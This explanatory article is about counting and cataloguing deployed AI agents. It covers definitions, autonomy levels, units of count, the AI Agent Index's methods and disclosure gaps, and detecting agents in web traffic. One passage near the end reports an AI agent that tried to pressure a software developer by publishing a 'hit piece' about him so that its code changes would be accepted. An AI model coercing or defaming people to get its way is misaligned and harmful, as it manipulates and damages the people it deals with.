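# How deployed AI agents are counted and catalogued

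## Deciding what to count

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out several actions towards a goal someone gave it. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like search the web, edit a file, send an email or move money. If a person wants a cheaper electricity contract, an ordinary chatbot explains how to find one, while an agent opens the comparison sites, fills in the forms and, if its settings allow, signs up.

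Companies run AI agents in customer service, software development and office administration, and private users run them on their own computers. No public register lists them, and the existing counts are partial. Researchers catalogue products, web infrastructure firms monitor traffic, survey companies ask managers, AI developers read their own logs, and analysts estimate numbers from chip shipments. The resulting figures, including forecasts, range from a few dozen to billions. Some of that spread is measurement error, but much of it arises because the people counting have not agreed on what to count.

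### What makes a system an agent

Even the companies that sell agents define them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two of their definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that sends every incoming invoice through the same five steps, with a language model reading the text at step two, arguably fits OpenAI's definition because it accomplishes a task on someone's behalf. It doesn't fit Anthropic's, because a programmer fixed the order of the steps. A company with a thousand such programs could therefore count a thousand agents or none, depending on the definition it uses.

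Older definitions are even broader. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) tabulates seven from computer science. The earliest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *Agentic AI* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, mentions a February 2026 OECD report that lists around ten proposed definitions, none universally accepted.

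People who need a yes or a no for each system tend to fall back on a list of properties. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 agent products, declined to pick a definition and required four properties that they took from earlier work:

- Autonomy: the system can operate with little human oversight and make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user.
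- Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into subgoals and making decisions that depend on one another over time.
- Action on an environment: through its tools it changes something outside the conversation, such as a file or a customer record.
- Generality: it can handle loosely specified instructions and adapt to new tasks, instead of performing one narrow function.

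This list merges earlier ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel listed autonomy, goal complexity, generality and "efficacy". *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) had earlier proposed underspecification (the system reaches a goal without a concrete specification of how), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Lassiter and Bent add learning and consistency over time, and have no separate heading for generality. The lists overlap more than their different vocabulary suggests.

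Every one of these properties comes in degrees, so anyone counting agents has to set a threshold, as Staufer and colleagues did when they required at least three autonomous tool calls. The choice of threshold changes the total, and the threshold for generality probably changes it most. An agent that only settles refund requests for a shop may plan, act and run unattended all night, but a generality test would still exclude it. The shop's security team would want it on their list, but someone worried about systems that can take on any task would not.

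### How much is left to the user

A yes-or-no label is too coarse for autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's remaining role. The last column of the table uses the same errand, a family holiday, as an example for each level.

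| Level | User's role | Division of work | Booking the holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A parent searches for hotels and asks the agent to summarise the reviews of one |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both work; the user can edit the plan or take over at any time | The agent compares flights while the parent chooses the hotel |
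| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences; the user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over | The agent drafts the whole trip, asks "beach or city?" and redrafts |
| L4 | Approver | The agent decides, and stops only for obstacles, passwords and consequential actions | The agent picks everything and waits once, at the payment page |
| L5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user has a log and an off-switch | The agent books and pays, and the parent finds the tickets in the inbox |

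*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces scales like this to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation. It uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues, as do Staufer and colleagues.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. In their running example, the model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the agent's interaction with its user changes. Stein (2026) reaches the same view by looking at practice in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, which holds that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration rather than its list of tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a settings file that governs permissions and a mode that skips permission prompts. It is near the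 bottom of the autonomy scale when a programmer approves each edit and near the top when a programmer turns off the prompts and leaves it to work unattended, even though the product and subscription are the same.

Staufer and colleagues found that autonomy levels vary within products across their catalogue. In a single product, ordinary chat is L1 and a "deep research" function runs at L3 to L5. HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build their own workflow agents, is at L1 to L3 while an employee designs the agent, and at L5 when a change in the company's data triggers it. Counting the products, even in a complete list, therefore doesn't give the number of autonomous agents.

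A count of systems that act without a person approving each step would exclude L1 and include L4 and L5, while L2 and L3 would depend on how long the agent works between exchanges. Two problems complicate this rough rule. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and an L4 agent whose user approves everything without paying attention is an L5 agent in practice. Their "user" may also be another AI agent, so an L1 agent can take every instruction from a second agent with no human involved. A count of unsupervised systems therefore has to follow the chain of requests back to a person.

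A high level of autonomy also does not imply much power. An agent that runs all day in the background but can call only a calculator is highly autonomous and nearly harmless.

### One firm and its several totals

Suppose everyone agreed on the definition. The numbers would still disagree, because "an agent" can be any of several units. A product is a named system that a developer offers, such as ChatGPT Agent, however many people use it. A deployment is one configured agent that an operator has put to work for one purpose. An instance is one running copy of an agent at a given moment, and a session is one run from start to finish. An account is a registration with some service. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running, as distinct from the developer who built it. (Feng and colleagues use "operator" more narrowly, for a user who steers every step.)

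A hypothetical mid-sized insurer uses 2 agent products. Its staff have configured 40 deployments of them, such as one that sorts claims and one that drafts letters. At the busiest moment of the month, 600 instances run at once, and over the whole month the firm starts 90,000 sessions. The firm can truthfully give its "number of agents" as 2, 40, 600 or 90,000.

The first three of those are stocks, meaning quantities that exist at a moment. Sessions are a flow, a quantity per month. The two kinds are connected by a simple rule, which queueing theorists call Little's law:

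average number running = sessions started per hour × average length of a session in hours

Suppose each session at the insurer uses one instance, lasts an hour, and falls within the month's 176 office hours. Then about 511 sessions start every hour and about 511 instances run at any time in office hours, which is compatible with a peak of 600. The average over all hours, including nights and weekends, is 125. If a faster model finishes the same jobs in half an hour, the office-hours stock drops to about 256, though the firm gives agents as much work as before. Because the stock of instances can fall while use holds steady or grows, a report of a "number running" means little without the time of day and the length of the runs.

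The choice of unit also changes how autonomous the firm looks. If 10 of its 40 deployments start by themselves whenever a claim arrives, and those 10 account for 80,000 of its 90,000 sessions, then 25% of the firm's agents are autonomous when counted by deployment and 89% when counted by session.

Published figures have these ambiguities. Fortune (2026) reported in January that McKinsey, the consulting firm, had grown from 3,000 agents to about 20,000 in eighteen months, alongside 40,000 employees. Market Realist relayed a later correction that put the number of agents nearer 25,000. The agents counted could be deployments, including some that a consultant set up once and never opened again, or personal copies of a few shared designs. *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026), a press release from the software vendor Gravitee, reports 7,239,650 agents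 in US and UK businesses, a third of them fully autonomous, but does not define what it counts as an agent.

The research firm Gartner expects the number of AI agents at a large company to rise from about 15 in 2025 to as many as 150,000 by 2028, according to InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), an article in the Greek trade press. This ten-thousandfold rise is easier to believe if what counts as an agent changes over that period, from projects that an IT department manages to helpers that any employee can create. Gartner also expects the agents to be only partly autonomous, with people still involved, so the agents in its forecast should not be counted as L5 systems.

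Counting accounts can also be misleading. Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million of them. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 February that the security firm Wiz had found roughly 17,000 humans behind those accounts, about 88 accounts each, and no mechanism to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Four days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the site showed more than 1.6 million registered agents. One account can also cover many agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a proposal for identifiers that would tell one AI system from another, points out that user accounts separate only the activities of different users' systems. If the insurer runs all 600 instances under one login, a website that counts accounts would count one agent.

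### Proxies, frames and coverage

Few people can directly observe agents outside their own systems, so most counts use a proxy, something countable that stands in for the number of agents, such as web requests or software downloads. Stein, for instance, uses downloads of the programs that offer tools to agents, and does not observe whether anyone calls the tools afterwards. A proxy can show a trend accurately even if it is a poor measure of the total. If people make ten downloads for every agent they run, and that ratio stays constant, a doubling of downloads indicates a doubling of agents, even if the ratio is unknown. But if automated test systems begin to download the same programs every night, the trend will be wrong too.

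Every count also has a sampling frame, the list from which the counter draws, such as a catalogue of products, a public code repository or a panel of managers. Anything not on the list cannot be counted. Coverage is the share of the target agents that a method can detect. A search of public code, for example, cannot detect an agent whose code a bank keeps private.

Two basic errors follow. A method may count things that are not agents, as Moltbook's total may have done with scripts and people, and as surveys do when, in Stein's complaint, they fail to distinguish the use of language models from the use of agents. Or it may miss things that are. With one record per agent, the correction is

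N = R × p / c

where N is the true number, R the number of records, p the share of records that really are agents, and c the coverage. Suppose that a method yields 1,000 records, of which 40% are agents, and covers a tenth of the field. Then N = 1,000 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 4,000. With coverage of 1%, N is 40,000.

Coverage, c, is harder to estimate than p. A researcher can estimate p by checking a sample of a hundred records, but the denominator of c is the unknown total, so estimating c requires a second, independent source. The two errors can also cancel. When p equals c, the raw count is exactly right, but a researcher can't tell from the data that this was luck.

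### Who wants the number

The right unit to count depends on how the count will be used. Financial regulators, for example, worry about many agents acting at once. Stein describes a trial project that tracked agents' transaction tools for the UK's financial authorities, and warns that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. For assessing that risk, the useful figure is the peak number of instances that share a model and can move money. A list of products is mainly useful for finding out which model each one uses.

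A company's security team needs to count deployments and record the owner and permissions of each. Gartner warns IT managers that staff who cannot get approved agents will turn to unapproved ones. An internal inventory is most likely to miss these deployments.

Economists want to measure how much work agents do. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, define an agent as one continuously running session and ask how many future hardware could support at once. They then convert this hypothetical count into hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, equivalent to a little over four full-time jobs. The conversion does not account for the quality of the work, as Li and Bye acknowledge, or for whether anyone will have a use for it.

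Some people want to know how many separate actors can run a general-purpose agent, because each actor can decide alone what to do with it. They need to count operators. One insurer running six hundred instances and six hundred hobbyists running one each add up to the same number of instances, but a rule that has to cover every operator would have to cover one party in the first case and six hundred in the second.

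| Question | Unit to count | The invented firm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are on offer, and what do their makers disclose? | Products | 2 |
| What has the firm put to work, and who answers for it? | Deployments | 40 |
| How many agents could make the same mistake at once? | Instances at peak, by model | Up to 600 |
| How much work do agents do? | Sessions, multiplied by their length | 90,000 hours a month, at an hour each |
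| How many parties can set a general agent running? | Operators | 1 |

The table has no row for accounts because few people want to know how many accounts there are. Published figures often count them anyway because websites and AI providers can do so easily, and most of those figures use accounts as a proxy for operators or instances.

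## Building a catalogue of agent products

Products are the easiest of these units to list, because companies have to name and advertise their agents to attract customers. A cataloguer still has to decide which of the many products sold as "AI agents" to include, and then collect the same facts about each one. The best-documented attempt is the 2025 AI Agent Index, the catalogue of 30 products that supplied several of the autonomy levels above. Staufer and colleagues published it in February 2026, revised it in May, and presented it in June at ACM FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference. It describes the market as of 31 December 2025. In July 2026, its website mentioned no newer edition.

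### From 95 candidates to 30

Staufer and colleagues began by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each in its web-research mode, for the most significant agents currently available, leaving out mere chatbots. In one prompt, they pasted in the list so far and asked what was missing. These searches produced 95 candidates. The researchers then checked the names against a Princeton leaderboard of agent evaluations, a commercial directory called AIAgentsList, and the previous year's Index. They also consulted two experts on the Chinese AI industry, in case the language barrier had caused them to miss any agents.

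These 95 names are the catalogue's sampling frame. A model that searches the web for "significant" agents will mostly find agents that people write about, so it could miss a product that insurers all use but rarely discuss online. That product would be excluded before anyone applied the criteria. Checking against other lists helps only if their compilers used different sources.

Each candidate then went through three sets of tests. The agency tests require all four properties from the previous section: autonomy, goal complexity, action on an environment and generality. Autonomy only has to reach L2, the level at which user and agent plan together and share the work, so systems in the Index don't necessarily run unattended. For action on an environment, a system needs write access to a computer and the ability to choose its own tools.

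The impact tests are looser, because one pass is enough:

- Public interest: at least 10,000 web searches, or at least 20,000 stars for an open-source project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark.
- Market significance: the developer has a market value of at least $1 billion.
- Developer significance: the developer appears in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), or has signed one of two sets of voluntary safety commitments.

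Finally, a system must pass all three practicality tests: it must be publicly available, work with little configuration and no software engineering, and be able to do general-purpose tasks, regardless of how its developer advertises it.

An open-source project with 20,000 stars passes the impact tests even if it has no investors. ABC Color's news article *La mayoría de los bots de IA carecen de información básica publicada* (2026) wrongly implies that every developer needs a billion-dollar valuation, listing it as a criterion alongside public availability.

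More seriously, none of the three routes measures use. An agent from a company worth $50 billion passes the impact tests even if no customer has ever opened it. Search volume comes closer, but it measures curiosity and is awkward to collect. A count of searches for "comet" would include people interested in astronomy as well as people looking for Perplexity's browser, so Staufer and colleagues had a language model write less ambiguous search terms and took estimates for the top five from Ahrefs, a company that sells search data. People also rarely search by name for an agent built into a larger business product, so such products tend to need one of the other two routes.

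Claude Code illustrates how a system qualifies for the Index. Its entry records 348,625 searches in its peak month, 50,700 GitHub stars and a developer valued at $183 billion that belongs to all the qualifying groups. It therefore passes every impact test, though it needs to pass only one. Whether it passes the practicality tests is less clear, because Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent and the Index excludes agents that only code. Staufer and colleagues include it because it can do general tasks by writing code. For example, if a user asks it to rename four thousand photographs by date, it will write and run a small program to do so.

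GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, meets the impact tests through Microsoft's size alone, but it is excluded because Staufer and colleagues judge it to be a narrow coding tool. That judgement is a close one and depends on what an annotator thinks a reasonable user could do with each product. The coding tools Cursor and Devin were also among the 95 candidates but not the final 30. Leaving these tools out makes sense in a study of general-purpose agents, but anyone measuring how far agents have spread through software development would need to include them.

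The hypothetical insurer's claims-sorting agent can't get its own entry because it isn't available to the public. If the insurer's staff built it with Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents, it falls under Copilot Studio's single entry, along with all the agents other customers have built there.

The figure of 30 depends on how Staufer and colleagues merge related products. When a company offers both a ready-made agent and a kit for building similar ones, they combine the two into one entry, unless the two products are meant for different audiences. OpenAI has five entries under this rule. A rule that merged more products would give it fewer entries, even if it still offered the same products.

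### Filling in the fields

The Index has 45 fields for each of its 30 products, or 1,350 in all. The fields include price, legal entity, underlying models, tools, approval requirements, off-switches and safety tests. Seven annotators, all authors of the paper, divided the work by field. The same person assessed autonomy levels for all 30 products, for example, so differences in strictness between annotators couldn't skew comparisons between products on that field.

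A second annotator then reviewed every entry, and the team settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%). This low rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because seeing the first answer makes a reviewer more likely to agree with it, and some fields, such as the product's name and website, leave no room for disagreement. As another check, GPT-5.2 with web search looked for primary sources on each entry and proposed a corrected version with a confidence rating. A person then compared the two versions and verified the sources.

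As a last step, Staufer and colleagues emailed each developer a link to the draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% responded, but only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments. The rest of the catalogue is therefore based on what outsiders could find in documentation, demonstration videos and governance documents. The annotators opened accounts and looked at interfaces where they could, but they ran no experiments. If a developer stated that its agent asks before every purchase, for example, they recorded the statement without testing it.

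The annotators distinguished between two kinds of blank. "None found" means that they searched and found no public information. "None" means that they confirmed the thing does not exist. Suppose that a company paid an outside firm to attack its agent and kept the results in a drawer. The field for third-party testing would read "None found", which is accurate, and a journalist who turned it into "the company did no outside testing" would be wrong. (A third label, "Not applicable", covers fields that make no sense for a product, such as a parent company for a firm that has none.)

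The number of fields without any public information also differs between the two versions of the paper. One gives 198 and the other gives 227, which is the figure on the website. Both versions use the same snapshot date, so changes in the products can't explain the difference. A gap of a few fields between two groups of products therefore doesn't mean much.

### Who builds the products, and how far they run alone

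Twelve of the 30 products, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, are chat applications with tools. Five work mainly by operating a browser, a computer or a phone, and 13 are business platforms where companies set up agents for their own workflows. Twenty-four of the 30 came out or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

Companies incorporated in the United States account for 21 of the 30 entries and Chinese companies for 5. The other four are Opera in Norway, SAP and n8n in Germany, and Manus, whose developer has its legal seat in the Cayman Islands. These figures count products, although Staufer and colleagues present them as shares of companies. The list on the AI Agent Index website has only 22 developers, because OpenAI has five entries, Google three, and Anthropic and Perplexity two each. Counted by developer, the US share falls from 70% to 59% (13 of 22), while China's rises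 from 17% to 23% because its 5 products come from 5 different companies.

The field for underlying models is probably the most useful in the catalogue. Only the large American laboratories and the Chinese developers use their own models. Most of the other products rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, although 9 of the 30 let the customer choose between providers. ABC Color quotes Staufer's warning that a price change, an outage or a safety regression in one model could therefore affect hundreds of agents. A financial regulator worried about simultaneous failures would consult these entries.

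Autonomy differs by category. Ordinary chat assistants sit at L1 to L3 because they do one batch of work and then wait for the next message. Browser agents sit at L4 to L5. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, works by itself once instructed, and the user has little chance to steer it until it finishes. Business platforms, like HubSpot Breeze, sit at L1 to L2 during design and often at L3 to L5 once the agent is running. Autonomy also varies within categories. Claude Code, for example, counts as a chat product but ranges from L1 to L4.

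These levels are closer to maximums than to averages. For platforms on which customers build agents, the annotators described the most capable agent a customer could readily configure. An L5 entry means that agents on that platform can run unattended, but it doesn't show how many customers use them that way. The approval fields have the same limit. Browser agents tend to ask only before steps such as logging in or paying, while command-line agents ask before they edit files or run commands, but the Index can't show how many users have turned these prompts off.

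Two smaller findings concern supervision. Four products (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) can act autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. Twelve of the 30 products give users no record of their usage, or only notify them when they reach a limit, so some operators would struggle to tell how much their own agents run.

### What developers disclose about safety

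Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, containment, the kinds of risk the developer evaluated, internal results, outside testing, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. That makes 240 safety entries across the 30 products, and in the revised paper 135 of them have no public information.

Some of those blanks may not be failures to disclose, since an empty field for known incidents can mean that nothing has gone wrong. According to the paper, only 5 products have a known incident or a reported security concern. But that field accounts for at most 25 of the 135 blanks. Without it, at least 110 of the remaining 210 fields are still empty, so the finding that developers publish little still holds.

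Twenty-five of the 30 products disclose no internal safety results, and 23 have no information on third-party testing. Of the 13 products that Staufer and colleagues place at the frontier of autonomy, only 4 come with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Many of the others rely on the maker of the underlying model to publish tests of that model. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), Staufer explained that this isn't enough because behaviour that matters for safety comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. For example, a model's refusal to write a threatening letter in a chat window doesn't show what it will do with access to someone's email account.

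Readers who want to reuse these numbers should recompute them from the data, which Staufer and colleagues have released in full. The first version of the paper counted 133 blank safety fields and reported that browser agents had the largest share, with 67 of 104 blank (64%), ahead of enterprise agents with 25 of 40 (63%). The two labels were swapped, since five browser agents with eight fields each have 40 fields in total, and 13 enterprise products have 104. The revision corrects this, but IBTimes Singapore's *Most AI Agents Skip Safety Reports* had already described browser agents as the most secretive group. The gap is so small that one more blank field would have given browser agents the largest share.

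Some tallies in the paper's prose don't match its entries either. The paper names five products with known incidents or reported concerns but omits Claude Code, whose entry lists a cyber-espionage campaign under that heading.

### Why 67 became 30

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, documented 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, more than twice as many as the later edition. The rules changed between editions, so the lower total does not imply that the market collapsed or consolidated in a year.

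| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Fields per system | 33 | 45 |
| Specialist agents | Many included | Excluded unless they can do general tasks |
| Academic projects | 18 of the 67 | No special provision; must pass the impact tests |
| Announced but unreleased systems | Some included at the authors' discretion | Excluded |
| Developers who responded | 36% | 23% |

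The exclusion of specialists probably matters most. In 2024, 50 of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or computer use, and many of the coding agents among them would fail the new requirement to be general-purpose. Most of the academic projects would struggle to pass the impact tests, since university groups have no market valuation and few research prototypes get 20,000 stars. The loss of these projects may also explain the drop in responses, as academics had answered more readily than companies.

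Casper and colleagues left IBM watsonx out of the 2024 edition because they saw no more agency in it than in ChatGPT-4o, the ordinary chatbot of the time. The 2025 edition includes watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for building agents. Casper and colleagues used their discretion to include Google's Project Mariner in 2024, before outsiders could use it, but it is not among the 30 products in the 2025 edition.

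Percentages are no safer to compare across editions than totals. In the first edition, 5 of 67 systems, or 7.5%, had public information about internal safety evaluations. In the second, 25 of 30 disclosed no internal results, which leaves 5, or 17%, so the share more than doubled while the number of systems stayed the same. The way missing information was recorded also changed. In the first edition, Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" wherever they found nothing, while the second distinguished a failed search from a confirmed absence. Only 9 fields stayed the same between editions.

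Measuring a trend would require applying the same criteria to both dates. Someone could apply the 2025 criteria to the December 2024 market, but they would have to find products that disappeared between the two dates and that no current website advertises. The release dates in the two editions do suggest growth. About half of the 67 systems in the earlier edition first appeared in the second half of 2024, and the newer Index shows a surge of releases in late 2024 and 2025.

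The second edition deliberately covers fewer systems than the first, with higher thresholds for impact, and records more about each. This follows the advice of Casper and colleagues, who said after the first edition that later surveys should limit either their breadth or their depth because the field was so badly documented. Even deciding whether a system qualified could be difficult. Staufer and colleagues accept that language models with web search could cover more ground, but they preferred careful work by people. That seems right to me for questions about approvals and off-switches, because the answers are buried in help pages and a shallow entry would leave them out.

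### Directories with hundreds of entries

Commercial directories take the opposite approach. AIAgentsList, one of the lists that Staufer and colleagues used as a cross-check, has more than 600 entries. On Product Hunt's *AI Agents List* page, its maker describes it as one place to find "all AI tools", with new ones added every day. He mentions prices, filters and side-by-side comparison, but no test of whether a tool plans or acts. This matters little to shoppers, but anyone who quotes 600 as a number of agents is including an unknown share of ordinary AI software.

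Duplicates also inflate such lists. The directory run by E2B, a company that provides secure environments for running AI-written code, lists BabyAGI, an early open-source program in which a language model works through its own to-do list. It has separate entries for BabyBeeAGI, BabyCatAGI, BabyCommandAGI, BabyDeerAGI, BabyElfAGI and BabyFoxAGI. The directory describes several of these as modifications of one another, including one that is only about 350 lines long. Whether the family counts as one agent or seven depends on the counting rule. The 2024 Index put different releases and configurations of a named system under one entry, and extending that rule to modified copies would give a count of one.

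Product Hunt's *The AI Agent Index* is a commercial directory unrelated to the academic catalogue of the same name. It covers six kinds of business agent, gives editorial scores, and is advertised as "built to be cited by AI systems". Repeating the model-assisted search of Staufer and colleagues will probably return some of its listings, which are not independent confirmation that a product matters.

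Directories are still useful as raw material, because a long, imprecise list can include products that a short one misses. A researcher could estimate what share of AIAgentsList's 600 entries are agents by applying the 2025 Index's agency tests to a random sample of 100. This would correct the count for false entries but not for agents missing from the directory.

### From products to running agents

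Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their selection deliberately excludes domain-specific agents and agents that companies use only internally. They describe the internal systems at leading AI companies as especially opaque. Smaller and newer products may disclose more or less than well-known ones, or carry different risks, so the findings on transparency may not apply to them. The annotators also relied on documentation in English and Chinese.

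Beyond these gaps in its list of products, the Index has a more basic limit as a count of agents, because its entries don't include numbers of users, deployments or instances. The "Who is using it" field describes types of customers. The description for Claude Code is, in effect, that individuals and companies use it for coding and prototyping, which would be true with a thousand users or ten million. A better-funded Index with 600 careful entries would have the same gap, because developers rarely publish these figures by product and the annotators could only record public information.

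In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, an American software developer, wrote that an AI agent had tried to pressure him into accepting its changes to an open-source project by publishing a "hit piece" about him on its blog. According to Free Malaysia Today, an anonymous person later claimed to own the agent and to have given it only general instructions to contribute to such projects. Shambaugh might have learned from a catalogue which product he was dealing with and whether its developer had published any safety tests, but he could not have learned who had set the agent running or how many others like it were working on other projects.

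A catalogue provides a list of product names, which other methods need. Survey researchers can ask managers about particular products, and web traffic analysts can search logs for them. Searching the logs is hard because only 7 of the 30 products have stable, published identifying text and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them.

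## Counting agents in web traffic

An agent that compares flights or fills in a form online has to send requests to a website, and a few infrastructure firms handle those requests for a large part of the web. Cloudflare, the best known, sits between its customers' sites and their visitors to speed up and protect the sites. It handles more than 81 million requests per second, according to *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025). Cloudflare and its competitors publish statistics on automated visitors, which in June 2026 led to the claim that AI agents had overtaken people as the main users of the internet. The data are real, but agents account for very little of the traffic they describe.

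### What a firm sees and how it sorts it

A request is a message a program sends to a website to get one item. When a person opens a news article, the browser first requests the page itself, a text file in HTML format, and then sends separate requests for the photographs, fonts and scripts. The infrastructure firm can record the time of each request, the network address it came from, and any information the program sent about itself. The firm doesn't see the instruction a user gave an agent or how many copies of the agent are running.

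The widest category is automated traffic, or "bots". Most kinds of bot are much older than language models, such as search-engine crawlers and programs that check whether a site is still up. Within this traffic, Shrivastava (2026), in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*, distinguishes three AI groups, using descriptions from Cloudflare and its competitor Fastly:

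- AI crawlers collect pages in bulk, for model training or for a search index.
- AI fetchers retrieve a page because a user has just asked an assistant something.
- AI agents carry out tasks of several steps, such as comparing flights and completing a form.

Suppose a woman wants to take a train to Lisbon. A crawler may have copied the railway's timetable months ago. When she asks a chatbot about the last train, a fetcher opens the timetable again. If she tells an agent to book a seat, it chooses the train, enters her name and goes to the payment page.

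Fetcher traffic varies with when people use the tools. Belson found that requests from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher, peaked in 2025 at up to 16 times their level at the start of the year. The requests also followed a weekly cycle and dipped from June to August, when students and many workers were on holiday. Crawler traffic in Fastly's data stays roughly level throughout the day.

The line between fetchers and agents is less clear. A research function that plans its own search and reads eighty pages may use the same fetcher as a single question about the weather, and the operators of the eighty sites can't tell the difference. The firms also sort the same bots differently. *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, calls fetchers "AI scrapers". Its shares for categories and named bots seem to add up only if it counts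 OpenAI's search bot, with 19.5% of AI-driven traffic, as a training crawler. Cloudflare treats that bot as part of ChatGPT's search feature.

Some bots have several purposes. Googlebot, for example, collects pages for both Google's search engine and its AI products. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare blog post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that such mixed-use bots made over 36% of crawler requests in June 2026, while another 52% were for AI training. That leaves at most 12% for everything else, including fetching pages for users.

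### How a site recognises an agent

The simplest way to count agents in web traffic is to use the user-agent strings in a site's log. A user-agent string is a line of text in each request that names the software, such as "GPTBot", but the name can be false. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests labelled as ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. A count by name therefore includes impostors and omits any agent that gives a browser's name instead of its own.

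A developer can also publish the network addresses its agents use, so that a site can compare each visitor's address with the list. This works for agents that run in the developer's own data centre, but an agent built into the browser on someone's laptop sends its requests from the laptop's address, which the list doesn't include.

Request signing is the strongest of the methods. The agent service signs parts of each request with a private key, and the site checks the signature with a matching public key that the service publishes. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key sent the request and that nobody has altered the signed parts. The standard RFC 9421 specifies how to sign web requests, and a newer scheme called Web Bot Auth applies this method to bots. However, the signature identifies the service, so requests from a million people's agents could all be signed with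 the same key. To tell those agents apart, a site would need some register of individual identities.

Firms also use a visitor's behaviour to infer what it is, which requires no cooperation from the developer but produces errors. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in Fortune, cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. Even a far more accurate detector could greatly overcount agents when they are rare. If a shop has 10,000 human visitors and 10 agents, and the detector mistakes 1% of people for agents, it will report 100 people as agents alongside the 10 real ones. Correcting the total requires knowing the error rate, which firms rarely publish.

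Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index have stable, published identifiers, which makes them easy to count. Another 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and at least 17 fall into neither group. Many of these 17 are business platforms, which often reach the web through another company's search or scraping service, so their requests carry that company's name. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. For 21 of the 30, the annotators found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

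These are shares of products, and the share of traffic covered could be much higher or lower. ChatGPT Agent's signature alone would cover most agent traffic if the product made most agent requests, but HUMAN Security's figures for 2025 suggest that it doesn't. The firm attributed 0.2% of AI-driven traffic to ChatGPT Agent and 0.4% to Perplexity's Comet browser. HUMAN Security can identify Comet even though the browser does not identify itself as an agent, a failure over which Amazon has threatened legal action.

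More agent services have become verifiable since the Index's cut-off in December 2025. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026), published under the label of Cloudflare's data service Radar, counts 21 AI assistants in Cloudflare's catalogue of verified bots in the first quarter of 2026. They include the coding agent Devin, Amazon's "Buy For Me" and Browserbase. The 21 may not all sign their requests, because Cloudflare also verifies bots by checking their addresses. For purchases, Akamai (2026), another large infrastructure firm, expects merchants to rely on schemes such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Skyfire's Know Your Agent. Cloudflare's *AI Insights* dashboard tracks the adoption of agent standards among the 200,000 most popular domains, but this measures how many websites are ready for agents rather than the number of agents. None of these sources gives the share of agent requests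 that are signed, which anyone counting agents would need.

### The day that bots passed people

On 3 June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic for the first time in the history of the internet, which he had expected to happen in 2027. The announcement was based on bots making 57.5% of requests for HTML pages, and the figure doesn't cover other kinds of requests (Digital Applied, 2026).

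Bots still make a minority of all requests. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, puts their share at 34.8% in June. For both figures to hold, a person's browser must make about two and a half times as many requests for each HTML page as a bot does. That is plausible because a browser also loads pictures and scripts, which a program that needs only the text can skip.

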